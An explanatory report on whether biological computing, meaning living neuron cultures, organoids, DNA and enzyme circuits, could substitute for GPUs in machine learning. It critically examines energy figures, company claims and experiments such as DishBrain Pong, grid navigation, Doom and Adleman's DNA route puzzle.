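# Whether biological computing could replace GPUs for machine learning

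## What a substitute for a GPU would have to do

Biological computing uses living cells, or biological molecules such as DNA and enzymes, to compute. Most of it still happens in research laboratories, but two companies, Cortical Labs in Australia and FinalSpark in Switzerland, let outside users run programs on living human neurons over the internet. Machine learning runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), silicon chips first designed for drawing images. GPUs are the most common accelerators, which are chips built for the large matrix multiplications in machine learning.

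People compare biological computing with GPUs mainly because of electricity use. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computing with living neurons, cites a projection that AI infrastructure's share of global energy consumption will nearly double between 2024 and 2030. The energy saving would be large if cells or molecules could do the same work with less, but whether they could depends first on what that work is.

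### The kinds of biological computing

The best-known kind uses living neurons, usually grown from stem cells, either as a layer in a dish (a neuron culture) or as a small ball of tissue (an organoid). Researchers place theculture or organoid on an electrode array, a chip that stimulates the neurons and records their electrical spikes. Cortical Labs' machine, the CL1, holds around 200,000 neurons, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. FinalSpark (2024) estimates that each of its organoids, which are half a millimetre across, contains 10,000 neurons.

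DNA circuits contain no cells. DNA strands with matching sequences bind to each other, and in a reaction called strand displacement, one strand pushes another off a third strand that they both match. Designers choose the sequences so that an output strand comes loose only when the right input strands are in the tube. The amount of each strand can represent a number.

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, can also form circuits. An enzyme's output rises with its input and then levels off. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of neural computing in unusual materials, notes that this curve closely resembles the response of a unit in an artificial neural network. Other groups rewire genes in living cells so that, for example, a bacterium makes a certain protein only when it meets a certain combination of chemicals.

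These families have little in common except that they are all called biological. Schottlender and colleagues exclude DNA and enzymes from their survey because the materials, the dynamics and the ways of getting data in and out differ from those of neurons. A good result with DNA is therefore not evidence that organoids would also work well.

Two related technologies, neuromorphic chips and brain-inspired software, are not biological. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, are silicon chips that borrow features of the brain, like spikes and memory placed beside computation. FinalSpark's *Unconventional Computing* mentions one example of brain-inspired software, snnTorch, a library for simulating spiking networks on ordinary digital hardware. The terms are easy to confuse. Schottlender and colleagues list eleven that overlap, including "neuromorphic computing" for silicon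 and "wet-neuromorphic computing" for living cells.

### What an accelerator does

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and turns it into another list by means of weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Take a layer with two inputs, 2 and 3, and two output units. The first output unit has the weights 0.5 and 1, the second has −1 and 0.5. Each unit multiplies every input by the matching weight and adds up the results:

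```
[ 0.5   1.0 ]   [ 2 ]   [  0.5×2 + 1.0×3 ]   [  4.0 ]
[-1.0   0.5 ] × [ 3 ] = [ -1.0×2 + 0.5×3 ] = [ -0.5 ]
```

That took six operations (four multiplications and two additions), where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear rule. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layer passes on 4 and 0. Fischer and colleagues point out that without such a rule, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication and could not learn anything that needs a decision boundary.

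Large models do the same thing with matrices that have thousands of rows. Each weight requires about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. A language model with 300 billion weights therefore needs about 600 billion operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) if it uses every weight, though many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Chips from NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs, have units called Tensor Cores, which multiply and add small matrices in a single instruction rather than number by number.

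Training searches for good weights, usually by gradient descent. Suppose the first output in the example should have been 3 instead of 4, so the error is 1. If the measure of badness (the "loss") is half the squared error, its slope with respect to each weight is the error times the input which that weight multiplied, which gives 2 for the first weight and 3 for the second. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.05, the weight 0.5 becomes 0.4 and the weight 1 becomes 0.85. The same inputs now give 0.4×2 + 0.85×3 = 3.35, which is closer to 3. Training repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

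Training a network with many layers involves using the error at the end to adjust weights near the beginning. The backpropagation algorithm passes the error backwards through the layers, again by matrix multiplication. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and the accelerator has to keep each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass is finished. Training on a GPU thus relies on reading every weight exactly and changing each one by a precise, tiny amount. Matter has no built-in backward pass. Fischer and colleagues write that "atoms neither store gradients nor provide explicit credit assignment".

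### A yardstick chip

NVIDIA's B300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, is a suitable GPU for comparison because its speed, power draw and rental price are all public. Its successor, Rubin, is faster, and NVIDIA publishes its speed and memory. But *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) reported in November that no cloud company rented Rubin on demand or listed an hourly rate, and that the power figure in circulation for it did not come from NVIDIA.

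| | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | 15 petaFLOPS | 35 petaFLOPS (training) |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 5 petaFLOPS | 17.5 petaFLOPS |
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB per second | 19.2 TB per second |
| Power | up to 1,400 W | about 2,300 W (reported, unofficial) |
| Rental | $9.50 per hour at Nebius | no public rate |

One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The speeds in the table are "dense" figures, meaning that the chip skips no multiplications. The rental rate comes from *AI Cloud pricing*, the price list of the cloud company Nebius, which also rents out the chip for as little as $0.99 an hour to customers who accept that Nebius may take the machine back at any moment. Thunder Compute (2026) found on-demand rates between $7.10 and $17.80 an hour at five providers in October 2026.

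Dividing a GPU's power by its speed gives the energy it uses per operation. At 1,400 watts and 15 petaFLOPS, that is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or roughly a tenth of a trillionth of a joule. The chip also needs other hardware to run. NVIDIA rates a complete server with eight of these GPUs at 14.5 kilowatts and 108 petaFLOPS, which raises the figure to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Both figures assume peak speed, which real programs seldom reach. At that speed, renting one GPU for an hour at $9.50 buys 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

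A substitute for a GPU would need more than fast arithmetic. At 4 bits each, 300 billion weights fill 150 gigabytes. The B300 could do the 600 billion operations for one token in 0.04 milliseconds, but reading the weights from memory takes about 19 milliseconds, so with a single user the arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many users' requests together, so that each weight is used in many multiplications every time it is read. Fischer and colleagues describe this movement of data between memory and processor as a major drain on time and energy in conventional machines. This is a real argument for biology, because memory and computation share the same place in a neural culture or a DNA circuit.

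A substitute for a GPU would not need to be exact to many decimal places. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, but NVIDIA adds a shared scale for every block of sixteen numbers and reports that accuracy is often within about 1% of what 8-bit numbers achieve. The substitute would need to be consistent, however. A GPU makes the same rounding errors whenever it repeats the same calculation in the same order, while the noise in a cell or a test tube differs from one run to the next.

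### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who ask whether biology could replace GPUs may have quite different things in mind.

The most demanding kind of substitute is a drop-in replacement, which would accept the weights of an existing language model and give essentially the same answers. To match one B300 GPU, it would have to hold about 300 billion weights at chosen values and use all of them many times a second. To replace the GPU in training as well, it would have to adjust those weights on command.

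A substitute that works differently from a GPU would have to reach the same results, but it would not have to multiply matrices. A dish of neurons would qualify if it could translate a text or recognise a tumour in a scan as well as a neural network on a GPU does. In reservoir computing, which is one such approach, engineers leave a complex physical system untrained and train only a simple readout of its responses. This avoids the problem of setting weights in living matter, but according to Fischer and colleagues, an untrained system may have to be substantially larger to reach comparable accuracy.

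A partial substitute would take over some workloads and leave the rest to silicon. Controlling a small robot is a candidate. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, names hybrids of biology and silicon as the long-term aim, with robot control as a possible use. Drug testing would not count as substitution. A drug company that tests a compound on living neurons wants to know how neurons react, so the test doesn't replace any work done on GPUs, though it may be a good business for the makers of biological computers.

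### How to compare them

The useful measure for comparing a biological machine with a GPU is energy per finished task, at the same quality of result. Power draw, the figure that companies quote most often, is a poor guide to this because it leaves out how long the task takes. If a 30-watt biological machine needs an hour for a task that a 1,400-watt GPU finishes in one second, the biological machine uses 108,000 joules and the GPU 1,400. The total also has to include the heaters, pumps, gas supply and electronics that keep the cells alive and connected, and the server and cooling around the GPU. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* raised the problem of relying on power draw when it covered a rack of 20 CL1 units that went on show in Singapore in August 2026. Cortical Labs puts each unit at about 25 watts, but the announcement gave no benchmark and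 no figure for the work done per watt.

Speed covers both how long one answer takes and how many answers arrive per hour. A slow machine can still produce many answers per hour if many copies run at once. Programmability is the ability to make the machine compute a chosen function, change that function later, and copy it to another machine. For a GPU, copying a trained model means copying a file. Reliability covers whether the same input gives the same answer over time and how long the machine lasts. Cost should be measured per task and include staff and consumables as well as hardware and electricity.

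A drop-in replacement would have to pass all of these tests at the scale of the B300. A partial substitute could be slow or awkward to program and still be worth using if it did one job better than the chip that does it now.

### What the companies and observers say

Cortical Labs has not been consistent about its ambitions. Its founder and chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, told Information Age in March 2026 that biocomputing is "not meant to replace traditional silicon" and pointed to drones and robots, which have to act in real time. But in its press release for the same event, the company offered the Australian government "a practical alternative to energy-intensive AI expansion". Among its partners in Singapore, NUS Medicine, the medical school that grows the neurons there, describes a new generation of infrastructure that would no longer rely solely on silicon. The data centre operator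 DayOne speaks more modestly of a "complement" to silicon, according to w.media's *DayOne, Cortical Labs, NUS Medicine launch Singapore’s first Biological Data Center Prototype* (2026).

The power figures also vary. Information Age gives 30 watts for a CL1, and The Next Web gives 25. But in an interview carried by NDTV, Chong said each unit uses less power than a handheld calculator. This cannot be true of the whole machine, because calculators run on a small fraction of a watt.

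Cortical Labs also says on its website that biological systems learn from smaller datasets than conventional computers do. That would make them more sample-efficient, meaning they improve more per example, regardless of the time or energy used. A machine could have this advantage and still use more electricity than a GPU, and it would matter most where examples are scarce.

In a 2024 article, FinalSpark wrote that living neurons may use over a million times less energy than digital processors. It based this figure on a comparison between a whole human brain, which uses 10 to 20 watts, and the Frontier supercomputer, which uses 21 megawatts, not on measurements of its own organoids. FinalSpark's home page promises AI growth "with no energy restrictions" and calls biocomputers much simpler to scale up than CPUs and GPUs. Yet in the 2024 article, FinalSpark also admits of living neurons, "We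 still do not know how to program them." National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* cites Johns Hopkins research for an even larger estimate, that biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by a factor of between one million and ten billion.

None of these statements describes a drop-in replacement. FinalSpark hopes for an equivalent that works by other means, and Chong's remark about drones and robots describes a partial substitute. Fischer and colleagues are closer to Chong. They find that no single material is best on every measure, and they treat physical neural computing as a complement to conventional accelerators.

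Outside the companies, expectations are lower. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says the technology could one day challenge chips from companies like Nvidia, but that this is "years or decades away". Thomas Hartung, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on biocomputing, told Spichak (*Biocomputing*, 2026) that a biological system that learns might need several years of training, which would limit its uses. He thinks the research could help engineers build better neuromorphic hardware. FinalSpark's co-founder Fred Jordan, who regards training as the field's biggest challenge, was more hopeful in the same article. He predicted that in ten years biocomputers will be "way more useful than quantum computers today", which is a much lower standard than matching a GPU.

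## Living neurons on electrodes and what they have learned

Neurons on electrodes have played simple video games, steered a simulated creature towards food and helped to classify simple patterns. In some of these experiments the cells appear to have learned, while in others ordinary software did the learning and the cells only transformed its input. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which parts of the device could change during the experiment.

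### From stem cells to a chip

Laboratory staff grow the neurons from a little blood or skin, as Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, explains in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. They turn cells from the sample into stem cells, which can keep multiplying, and then turn the stem cells into neurons, so they don't need to take any from a brain.

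Zhou and colleagues, who ran a large navigation experiment on Cortical Labs' CL1 machines, grew two types of neuron, one like those of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and one like those of the hippocampus (a region involved in memory). After 30 to 40 days, they froze the young neurons in liquid nitrogen. To start a culture, they thawed a vial and used it only if more than 90% of its cells were alive.

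They then coated a 60-electrode chip with substances that neurons stick to, and placed the neurons on it in a five-microlitre drop. A mixed culture received 100,000 neurons of each type. Some cultures also had a layer of astrocytes, cells that support neurons in the brain. Neurons on a chip connect to one another without guidance. Before testing each culture, the team kept it at 37 °C for another 60 days and replaced half of its nutrient liquid three times a week.

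When a neuron fires, it gives off a small electrical pulse that a nearby electrode can record. An electrode can also make nearby neurons fire by delivering a pulse of current. Stewart, Lawson and colleagues (2026), who work at Cortical Labs, write that neurons can process information reliably only if the inputs are consistent in time and structure. In practice, this means controlling pulses to within microseconds and synchronising them across many electrodes.

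### One move, from input to feedback

Zhou and colleagues describe a round of computation as three functions applied in turn:

```
y = d( b( e(x) ) )
```

Here x is the input from the task, e is the encoding, b is the biological network's response to the stimulation, d is the decoding and y is the output. In the experiment, a simulated creature searches a 6 × 6 grid for food that gives off a smell. At each step the neurons receive a signal about where the smell is strongest, and their activity determines whether the creature moves forward, turns left or turns right.

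The input x is a single number. It is −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and 1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The encoding e converts this number into a frequency F of electrical pulses:

```
F(x) = Fmin + (Fmax − Fmin) × (x − xmin) / (xmax − xmin)
```

If the frequency ranges from 4 to 60 pulses per second, an input of −1 gives 4, 0 gives 32 and 1 gives 60. A group of electrodes in the middle of the chip delivers these pulses in unison and with the same strength.

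The pulses make nearby neurons fire, those neurons set off others, and activity spreads across the chip. This is b, the only part of the formula that no engineer wrote. Its exact form is unknown. It also changes over time, because the network adapts to stimulation and drifts even without it. The same pulses can therefore produce a different response later in the day.

For the decoding d, the software counts spikes in three regions around the input electrodes, one for each possible move, and picks the region with the largest relative increase over its normal count. Suppose the "left" region normally produces 10 spikes in the time allowed and now produces 12, the "forward" region goes from 6 to 9, and the "right" region goes from 18 to 20. The right region has the most spikes, but the forward region's count has risen by half, the largest relative increase, so the creature moves forward.

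The signal enters in the middle of the chip as a rhythm, and the answer is read from where the neurons are active. The three output regions are equally far from the input electrodes, so the wiring doesn't favour any of them. If the creature makes the right move more often than it would by chance, the neurons must have linked rhythm to location.

The electrodes give feedback after each move. If the creature has reached the food or moved closer to it, they deliver five regular bursts of pulses at 100 per second. If it has hit a wall or moved away from the food, randomly chosen electrodes deliver pulses at random times.

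This feedback is based on neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that neural systems are driven to make their surroundings predictable. In Scientific American, Kagan explains that cells cannot predict random signals, so they can make their environment predictable only by avoiding the moves that lead to those signals. The experiments test whether such feedback works, but they do not establish that the free energy principle is the reason.

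This kind of feedback is much cruder than backpropagation, which gives every weight its own correction. The culture receives one signal for good moves and another for bad ones, and any useful change in its connections has to come from the cells' own biology.

### Training a readout instead of the neurons

Reservoir computing avoids this difficulty by training only a readout of the neurons' responses. For each possible answer, the readout typically computes a weighted sum of the signals from many electrodes, then picks the answer with the highest sum. An ordinary computer calculates the weights.

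Feng Guo of Indiana University Bloomington and colleagues used this method in 2023 for Brainoware, a system that computes with brain organoids. In a 2026 experiment, researchers applied the same method to images. They grew neurons on an array with hundreds of electrodes, stimulated some of the electrodes in the shape of a pattern, and recorded the response at the rest. They started with single points, then used slanted bars, shapes like the digits on a digital clock, and handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of test images.

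Such a system can classify images correctly even if the neurons learn nothing, and a good score may not show that they helped. A linear readout trained directly on the pixels of MNIST gets about nine in ten digits right. The neurons contribute only if the readout does better on their responses than on the raw input. This is possible in principle because a network of neurons responds nonlinearly, so its responses can separate patterns that a weighted sum of pixels cannot.

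The two methods also differ in whether the cells should change. A culture has to change with experience to learn, while a reservoir has to keep responding the same way, because a readout trained on today's responses will make mistakes if the neurons respond differently tomorrow. The paper on the image experiment lists noise, spontaneous activity and differences between sessions as sources of variation.

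Combining several pieces of tissue can reduce the effect of this variation. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports that human forebrain organoids about a millimetre wide, when combined, processed touch data from Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy.

For machine learning in general, a reservoir of neurons would replace the fixed, early part of a neural network. Silicon still does the readout, which is a matrix multiplication.

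### Pong and the dispute over its wording

The best-known claim that neurons in a dish can learn comes from an experiment that Kagan and colleagues published in *Neuron* in October 2022. They connected mouse and human neurons to a simplified version of Pong, in a system they called DishBrain. The place and rate of the stimulation indicated where the ball was, and activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. *Scientific American* reports that they learned to play within minutes.

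Kagan and colleagues compared these cultures with several control conditions, because stimulation alone can make a culture more active, and a more active culture might move the paddle more and hit the ball more often by luck. They found that learning over time depended on structured feedback about the results of the culture's own actions.

The paper's wording was more controversial than its data. Its title says that neurons in a dish "learn and exhibit sentience". In Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, Adeel Razi, one of the scientists involved, also described a task in which cell cultures "exhibit sentience" by returning the ball. In everyday language sentience means the capacity to feel, but the experiment measured only whether the paddle met the ball. The blog post *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022) answered "yes and no" to the question of whether scientists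 had taught brain cells to play Pong. It called the science fascinating but criticized the hyping of an incremental advance into a "new science".

Cortical Labs' researchers have since become more careful. Kagan told Scientific American that a culture is not even as complex as an insect, though it is tempting to say the cells like playing a game. Zhou and colleagues define learning as a change in the culture that improves measurable performance, and they avoid the word "memory" because their framework does not yet formally define it. The company is bolder in its marketing and still says on its home page that the neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong", although the page also links to a letter calling for agreed terms in the field.

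Researchers at the company also compared the Pong cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network in software learns by trial and error. In two papers from 2022 and 2025, they reported that the cultures were more sample-efficient, meaning that they improved more than the software when it was limited to the number of games the neurons had time to play.

That limit on the number of games exists only because neurons have to play in real time. A computer can simulate thousands of games of Pong in the time a culture needs for a few dozen, so the advantage has little practical value for a video game. It would matter more for a robot in a real building, where every attempt takes time and a failure may break something.

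### Finding food on a grid

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence so far that a culture can learn a task. Earlier groups had mostly chosen their stimulation settings by rule of thumb, but Zhou and colleagues searched for good ones systematically. They varied six settings, with four values each for the lowest and highest pulse frequency, and three values each for current strength, pulse length, time-step length and the number of time steps per move. This gives 1,296 combinations.

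In the first stage, the researchers tested these combinations on 16 cultures in runs of 30 moves. They then repeated the 64 most promising combinations four times each on ten other cultures. Five of these cultures made 150 moves in a row, and the other five made theirs in five rounds of 30, with a two-minute rest after each. Altogether the 26 cultures spent about 4,000 hours on the task, and 12 combinations led to consistent improvement.

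The score was the total reward divided by the highest reward possible. Reaching the food earned 2 points, hitting a wall lost 0.2, and other moves gained or lost a little depending on whether the smell became stronger. With the best settings, cultures playing without a break scored 3.6 times as high as a control that fed recordings of spontaneous neural activity into the game. When cultures rested between rounds, they scored 5.6 times as high as the control.

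Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the culture's move matched the signal it had just received. Random moves would match 33% of the time. The table shows results for the cultures that had rests.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% of settings | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Best 1%, decoder regions shuffled | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
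| No cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The last two rows are controls. In the no-cells control, the researchers ran the game on a chip with nutrient liquid but no neurons. The score stayed far below chance, probably because an empty dish gives the decoder almost nothing to count. This rules out the electronics solving the task alone. In the shuffled control, they reassigned the three output regions in recordings from the best runs, so that activity in the "left" region might count as "forward". The improvement disappeared. A general rise in activity would still have improved the score after shuffling, so the neurons must have become active in the right places.

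The encoding and decoding stayed the same throughout each run, so if the creature got better at finding food, the change had to be in the culture. This is the design's main strength, and the Doom demonstration that made headlines the same year lacks it.

The learning was modest. Even in the last round, the best cultures chose the matching move only about half the time. They had mostly learned when to move forward. When the researchers swapped the left and right regions but kept "forward" in place, much of the improvement remained, with matching moves rising from 33% to 41%.

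Selection could also make the results look better than they are. Anyone who tries many settings on noisy cells and then looks at the top 1% will find some scores that are high by luck. The shuffled control does not remove this problem, because the researchers picked those recordings for their high scores with the correct decoder, and any other decoder would probably do worse on them. But luck alone should raise all five rounds about equally, whereas among the best 10% the score rose gradually from round to round. Zhou and colleagues also report that settings found on some cultures led to learning in others. A stricter test would fix the 12 best settings in advance and try them on new cultures.

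The long search shows how sensitive the cells are to the way engineers stimulate them. With the worst 1% of settings, the share of matching moves fell from 21% to 16% as the cultures gained experience. The maximum pulse frequency was the setting that mattered most, and moderate values of 40 to 60 pulses per second worked best.

### How strong was the opponent?

Zhou and colleagues also compared the cultures with a DQN, a program that uses a small neural network to estimate how much reward each possible move will bring. With the same number of moves, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN when they played without a break and 1.25 times as high with rests. Both differences were statistically significant.

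The comparison favored the DQN in some ways. The researchers tried about 9,500 combinations of settings for it, many more than for the neurons, and chose settings that suited the short run. They also compared the same share of top-performing settings from each side, so selection should have helped both.

But the network was tiny, with only eight hidden units (the units between its input and output), and it learned from each move only once. A standard DQN stores its past moves and learns from them many times, which takes very little computation. Without this replay, the DQN had the same experience as the neurons, but it lost an advantage that software would have in any real use.

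More practice also helped the DQN. Zhou and colleagues let it play for up to 1,000 rounds instead of five, and its score levelled off at about 0.75 of the maximum. It needed at least 20 rounds to reach the score that the cultures had after five. The cultures were therefore more sample-efficient, but the difference matters little in practice because a computer can play fifteen or twenty extra rounds of a grid game in a fraction of a second. A culture needs two to four seconds for each move and then twice as long for the feedback. The cultures were still improving in the fifth round, and it is unknown how well they would do with more practice.

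The task is simple enough to solve without a neural network. With three possible inputs and three possible moves, a table of nine numbers could store everything worth learning. A fixed rule would also work: move forward if the smell is ahead, turn left if it is on the left, and otherwise turn right. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods because they wanted a baseline with learning dynamics closer to those of neurons. That choice is reasonable for testing whether neurons learn, but the table is the more relevant baseline for someone choosing hardware, and it would run on the cheapest chip available.

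The result therefore supports the narrow claim that a culture with well-chosen settings can learn a very simple task in fewer attempts than one small neural network. Zhou and colleagues call the setup a proof of concept, and they do not know whether it would work with richer input such as images. They also note that each run began only two minutes after the previous one, so earlier stimulation may have affected later results.

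### Doom and the question of who was playing

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video in which about 200,000 human neurons on a chip played Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Doom is much harder than Pong because it has corridors, enemies and a three-dimensional view. *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* (Hashemi, 2026) says the cells are not very good at the game, and Scientific American describes their play as clumsy and says the character died often.

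The demonstration grew out of a hackathon that Cortical Labs organised with Stanford University. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, combined the neurons with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *doom-neuron*, Cole's public code for the project, a software neural network takes the screen and the distances to nearby walls as input and sets which electrodes to stimulate, how strongly and how often. The neurons respond with spikes, which a software decoder turns into actions through a weighted sum.

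PPO trains the first network while the game runs, and by default the weights of the decoder can change too. This sets Doom apart from the other experiments:

| Experiment | Encoding | Decoding | What could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (2022) | fixed | fixed | the neurons |
| Image reservoir (2026) | fixed | trained | the readout |
| Grid navigation (2026) | fixed | fixed | the neurons |
| Doom (2026) | trained | trained | the software, the neurons or both |

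Cole acknowledged the difficulty in his notes on a more complex version of the decoder. He wrote that it "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to choose actions itself instead of translating what the neurons do. He thought random noise from the simulator he had used for testing might be the cause. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, drew attention to this remark a few days after the video appeared.

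Cole answers the worry with two ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to find out what it contributes. One replaces the neurons' spikes with zeros, and the other replaces them with random numbers. Cole reports that the system learned nothing in either case but did learn with real spikes from the CL1.

The ablations show that the signal from the neurons matters, but not that the neurons learned. In the version used for the video, the action is a weighted sum of the spikes with no constant added. If all the spikes are set to zero, the sum is zero whatever is on the screen. Replacing the spikes with random numbers also removes all information about the screen. If the neurons never learned and only passed on the stimulation in a consistent way, with some noise, the software could still learn to play through them, and either ablation would still end that learning.

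Another of Cole's tests comes closer to isolating the neurons' contribution. He froze the weights of the encoding network and still saw the reward improve, but he gives no figures and does not say whether he also froze the decoder. If he did, the improvement had to come from the neurons, as in the grid experiment.

It is also unclear whether the neurons helped or hindered. Scientific American reports that the combined system did better than the algorithm alone. If "alone" means with the spikes switched off, the comparison is unfair for the reason above. A fair test would bypass the neurons by connecting the encoding network directly to the decoder. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* suggests that the cells did learn something, but that the AI might have played better without them.

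The magazine R&D World tried to settle the matter by running Cole's code 451 times on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and 150 times on a MacBook (*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz, 2026). The lowest possible score was −1,000, and Buntz counted any run above −600 as a breakthrough. On the GPU, 27% of runs with the signal intact passed this mark, compared with 7% of those with random numbers and 8% of those with zeros. The character never killed an enemy in these runs, so a better score meant surviving longer.

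These runs used no living neurons because, as Buntz makes clear, the magazine had none. The "intact" signal came from software. According to Cortical Labs' *Simulator-Only Components*, the company's simulator generates random spikes unless the user supplies a recording or another source of data. Buntz does not say which setting he used, but if it was the default, he compared one kind of random signal with another.

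Random spikes could still have produced the gap. In Cole's code, the intact signal consists of spike counts, which are whole numbers, while the random test uses numbers between 0 and 1. Larger inputs could make the decoder's choices more decisive, and that alone might help the character survive. Chance may also have contributed, because Buntz found that the results depended heavily on the random starting point of each series, and there were only 15 starting points on the GPU.

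Buntz concludes that the decoder is not simply ignoring its input, and that only a test with living neurons can show whether they learn. The second conclusion is right, but we can learn little about biology from the first, because the runs only show how the software behaves with different streams of numbers. A convincing test would use living neurons, freeze both the encoding and the decoding, and publish the scores. Until then, Doom is better evidence that the CL1 can connect neurons to a complicated program in real time than that neurons can learn a complicated game.

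### Linking fifteen units

Cortical Labs' newest system, HIVE, links 15 CL1 units. The company presented it at the first International Conference on Organoid Intelligence, held in Washington, D.C., on 26 and 27 October 2026. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) covered the system on the second day. The published figures come from press reports.

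*Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated character again moves across a grid to reach a target. A DQN reached about 32% of the maximum score, and the best single CL1 reached 40%. The score rose to about 70% when several units decided together on each move, and to about 80% when the researchers divided the work between specialised groups of units. In a separate test, linking seven units raised symbol recognition accuracy from about 80% to 99%.

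The reports omit how much practice the DQN had. The best single CL1 scored 1.25 times as high as the DQN (40% against 32%), exactly the ratio that Zhou and colleagues found when both sides had only five rounds of 30 moves. The task also seems to be the same, so the 32% probably comes from the same short run. In that case, the DQN could have scored much higher with more practice, since the one in the earlier study eventually reached about 75%. HIVE's 70% to 80% would then roughly match the score of a well-practised network with eight hidden units.

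The comparison is also between a group of learners and a single learner. Combining learners is a standard way to improve results in machine learning, because they make different mistakes. Fifteen DQNs voting on each move would probably beat a single DQN too, but no such test appears in the press reports.

The same effect could explain the result in symbol recognition. If seven units each recognise a symbol correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least four are right is about 97%. With more than two symbols to choose from, the wrong votes also tend to split between different answers, which raises the accuracy further. Simple voting could therefore produce a score of about 99%, even if connecting the neurons gave them no new ability.

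Cortical Labs makes a stronger claim about cooperation. Edwards reports that the groups of neurons appeared to divide the task between them without being taught to. But Edwards also attributes the best score to a setup in which the researchers divided the work. Perhaps both happened in different tests. To show that the division arose by itself, the company would have to publish what each unit did over time and compare it with what unconnected units did.

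A clearer benefit of linking units is reliability. One culture may perform well one day and badly the next, but a group can continue if one member stops responding. Kagan emphasised at the launch that collective systems perform more consistently, according to MATR's *Linking 15 Biological Computers Surpasses Conventional AI Performance* (2026). The company next wants to study how neurons exchange information across linked machines and whether a larger network would perform better.

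## Computation with DNA, enzymes and engineered cells

Chemists design every part of a DNA circuit and set a weight by measuring out a certain amount of DNA, whereas nobody chooses the strength of each connection in a culture of neurons. DNA circuits therefore resemble GPUs and other accelerators more closely than neuron cultures do, although the first DNA computer did not work like a neural network.

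### Adleman's route puzzle

Adleman (1994), in *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems*, used DNA to solve a small case of the directed Hamiltonian path problem. The case was a map of seven points with one-way roads between some of them, and the task was to find a route from point 0 to point 6 that enters every other point exactly once. Anyone can solve a map this small by looking at it, but Adleman chose the problem because the known algorithms for it could take impractically long even on maps of modest size.

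A strand of DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A binds to T and C binds to G, so two strands stick together if their letters match in this way. Adleman gave each point a random sequence of 20 letters. Each road was a strand that combined the last ten letters of the point where it starts with the first ten letters of the point where it ends. With the sequences shortened to six letters, two roads could look like this:

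```
point 2: TATCGG     point 3: GCTATT     point 4: CCGAAT

road 2→3: CGGGCT    (end of 2, start of 3)
road 3→4: ATTCCG    (end of 3, start of 4)

end to end: CGG GCTATT CCG
```

The two roads, placed end to end, form the whole sequence of point 3 where they meet. Adleman therefore added "splints", strands that each bind to the sequence of one point. The splint for point 3 holds a road into that point next to a road out of it, and an enzyme joins the two.

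Adleman used about 30 trillion copies of each road. After four hours at room temperature, the tube contained long strands that represented random routes through the map. Most of these routes were wrong, so he filtered them:

1. He multiplied only the strands that began at point 0 and ended at point 6, using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA between two chosen sequences.
2. He sorted the strands by length in a gel and cut out those with 140 letters, the length of a route through seven points.
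3. He used magnetic beads carrying a sequence that binds to point 1, and kept only the strands that stuck to them. He then did the same for points 2, 3, 4 and 5.
4. He multiplied whatever was left and checked whether there was any DNA.

The experiment found a route, and further PCR showed that it visited the points in the right order. The computation took about seven days of laboratory work, including a full day for the step that used beads.

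Adleman counted each joining of two strands as one operation. By that count, the first step alone performed about 10¹⁴ operations, and in principle each needed very little energy. But the method forms routes at random, so the amount of DNA has to grow exponentially with the number of points.

Adleman was unsure whether such operations could solve real problems. He thought that multiplying two 100-digit numbers, which is easy for an electronic computer, would be "a daunting task" with the molecular methods of the time. This is a serious weakness for machine learning, because a neural network has to perform specific calculations on given numbers, and generating random candidates and discarding most of them does not help with that.

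### How one strand replaces another

Strand displacement is better suited to arithmetic. The steps also run without manual intervention between them, because each reaction produces the strand that starts the next one.

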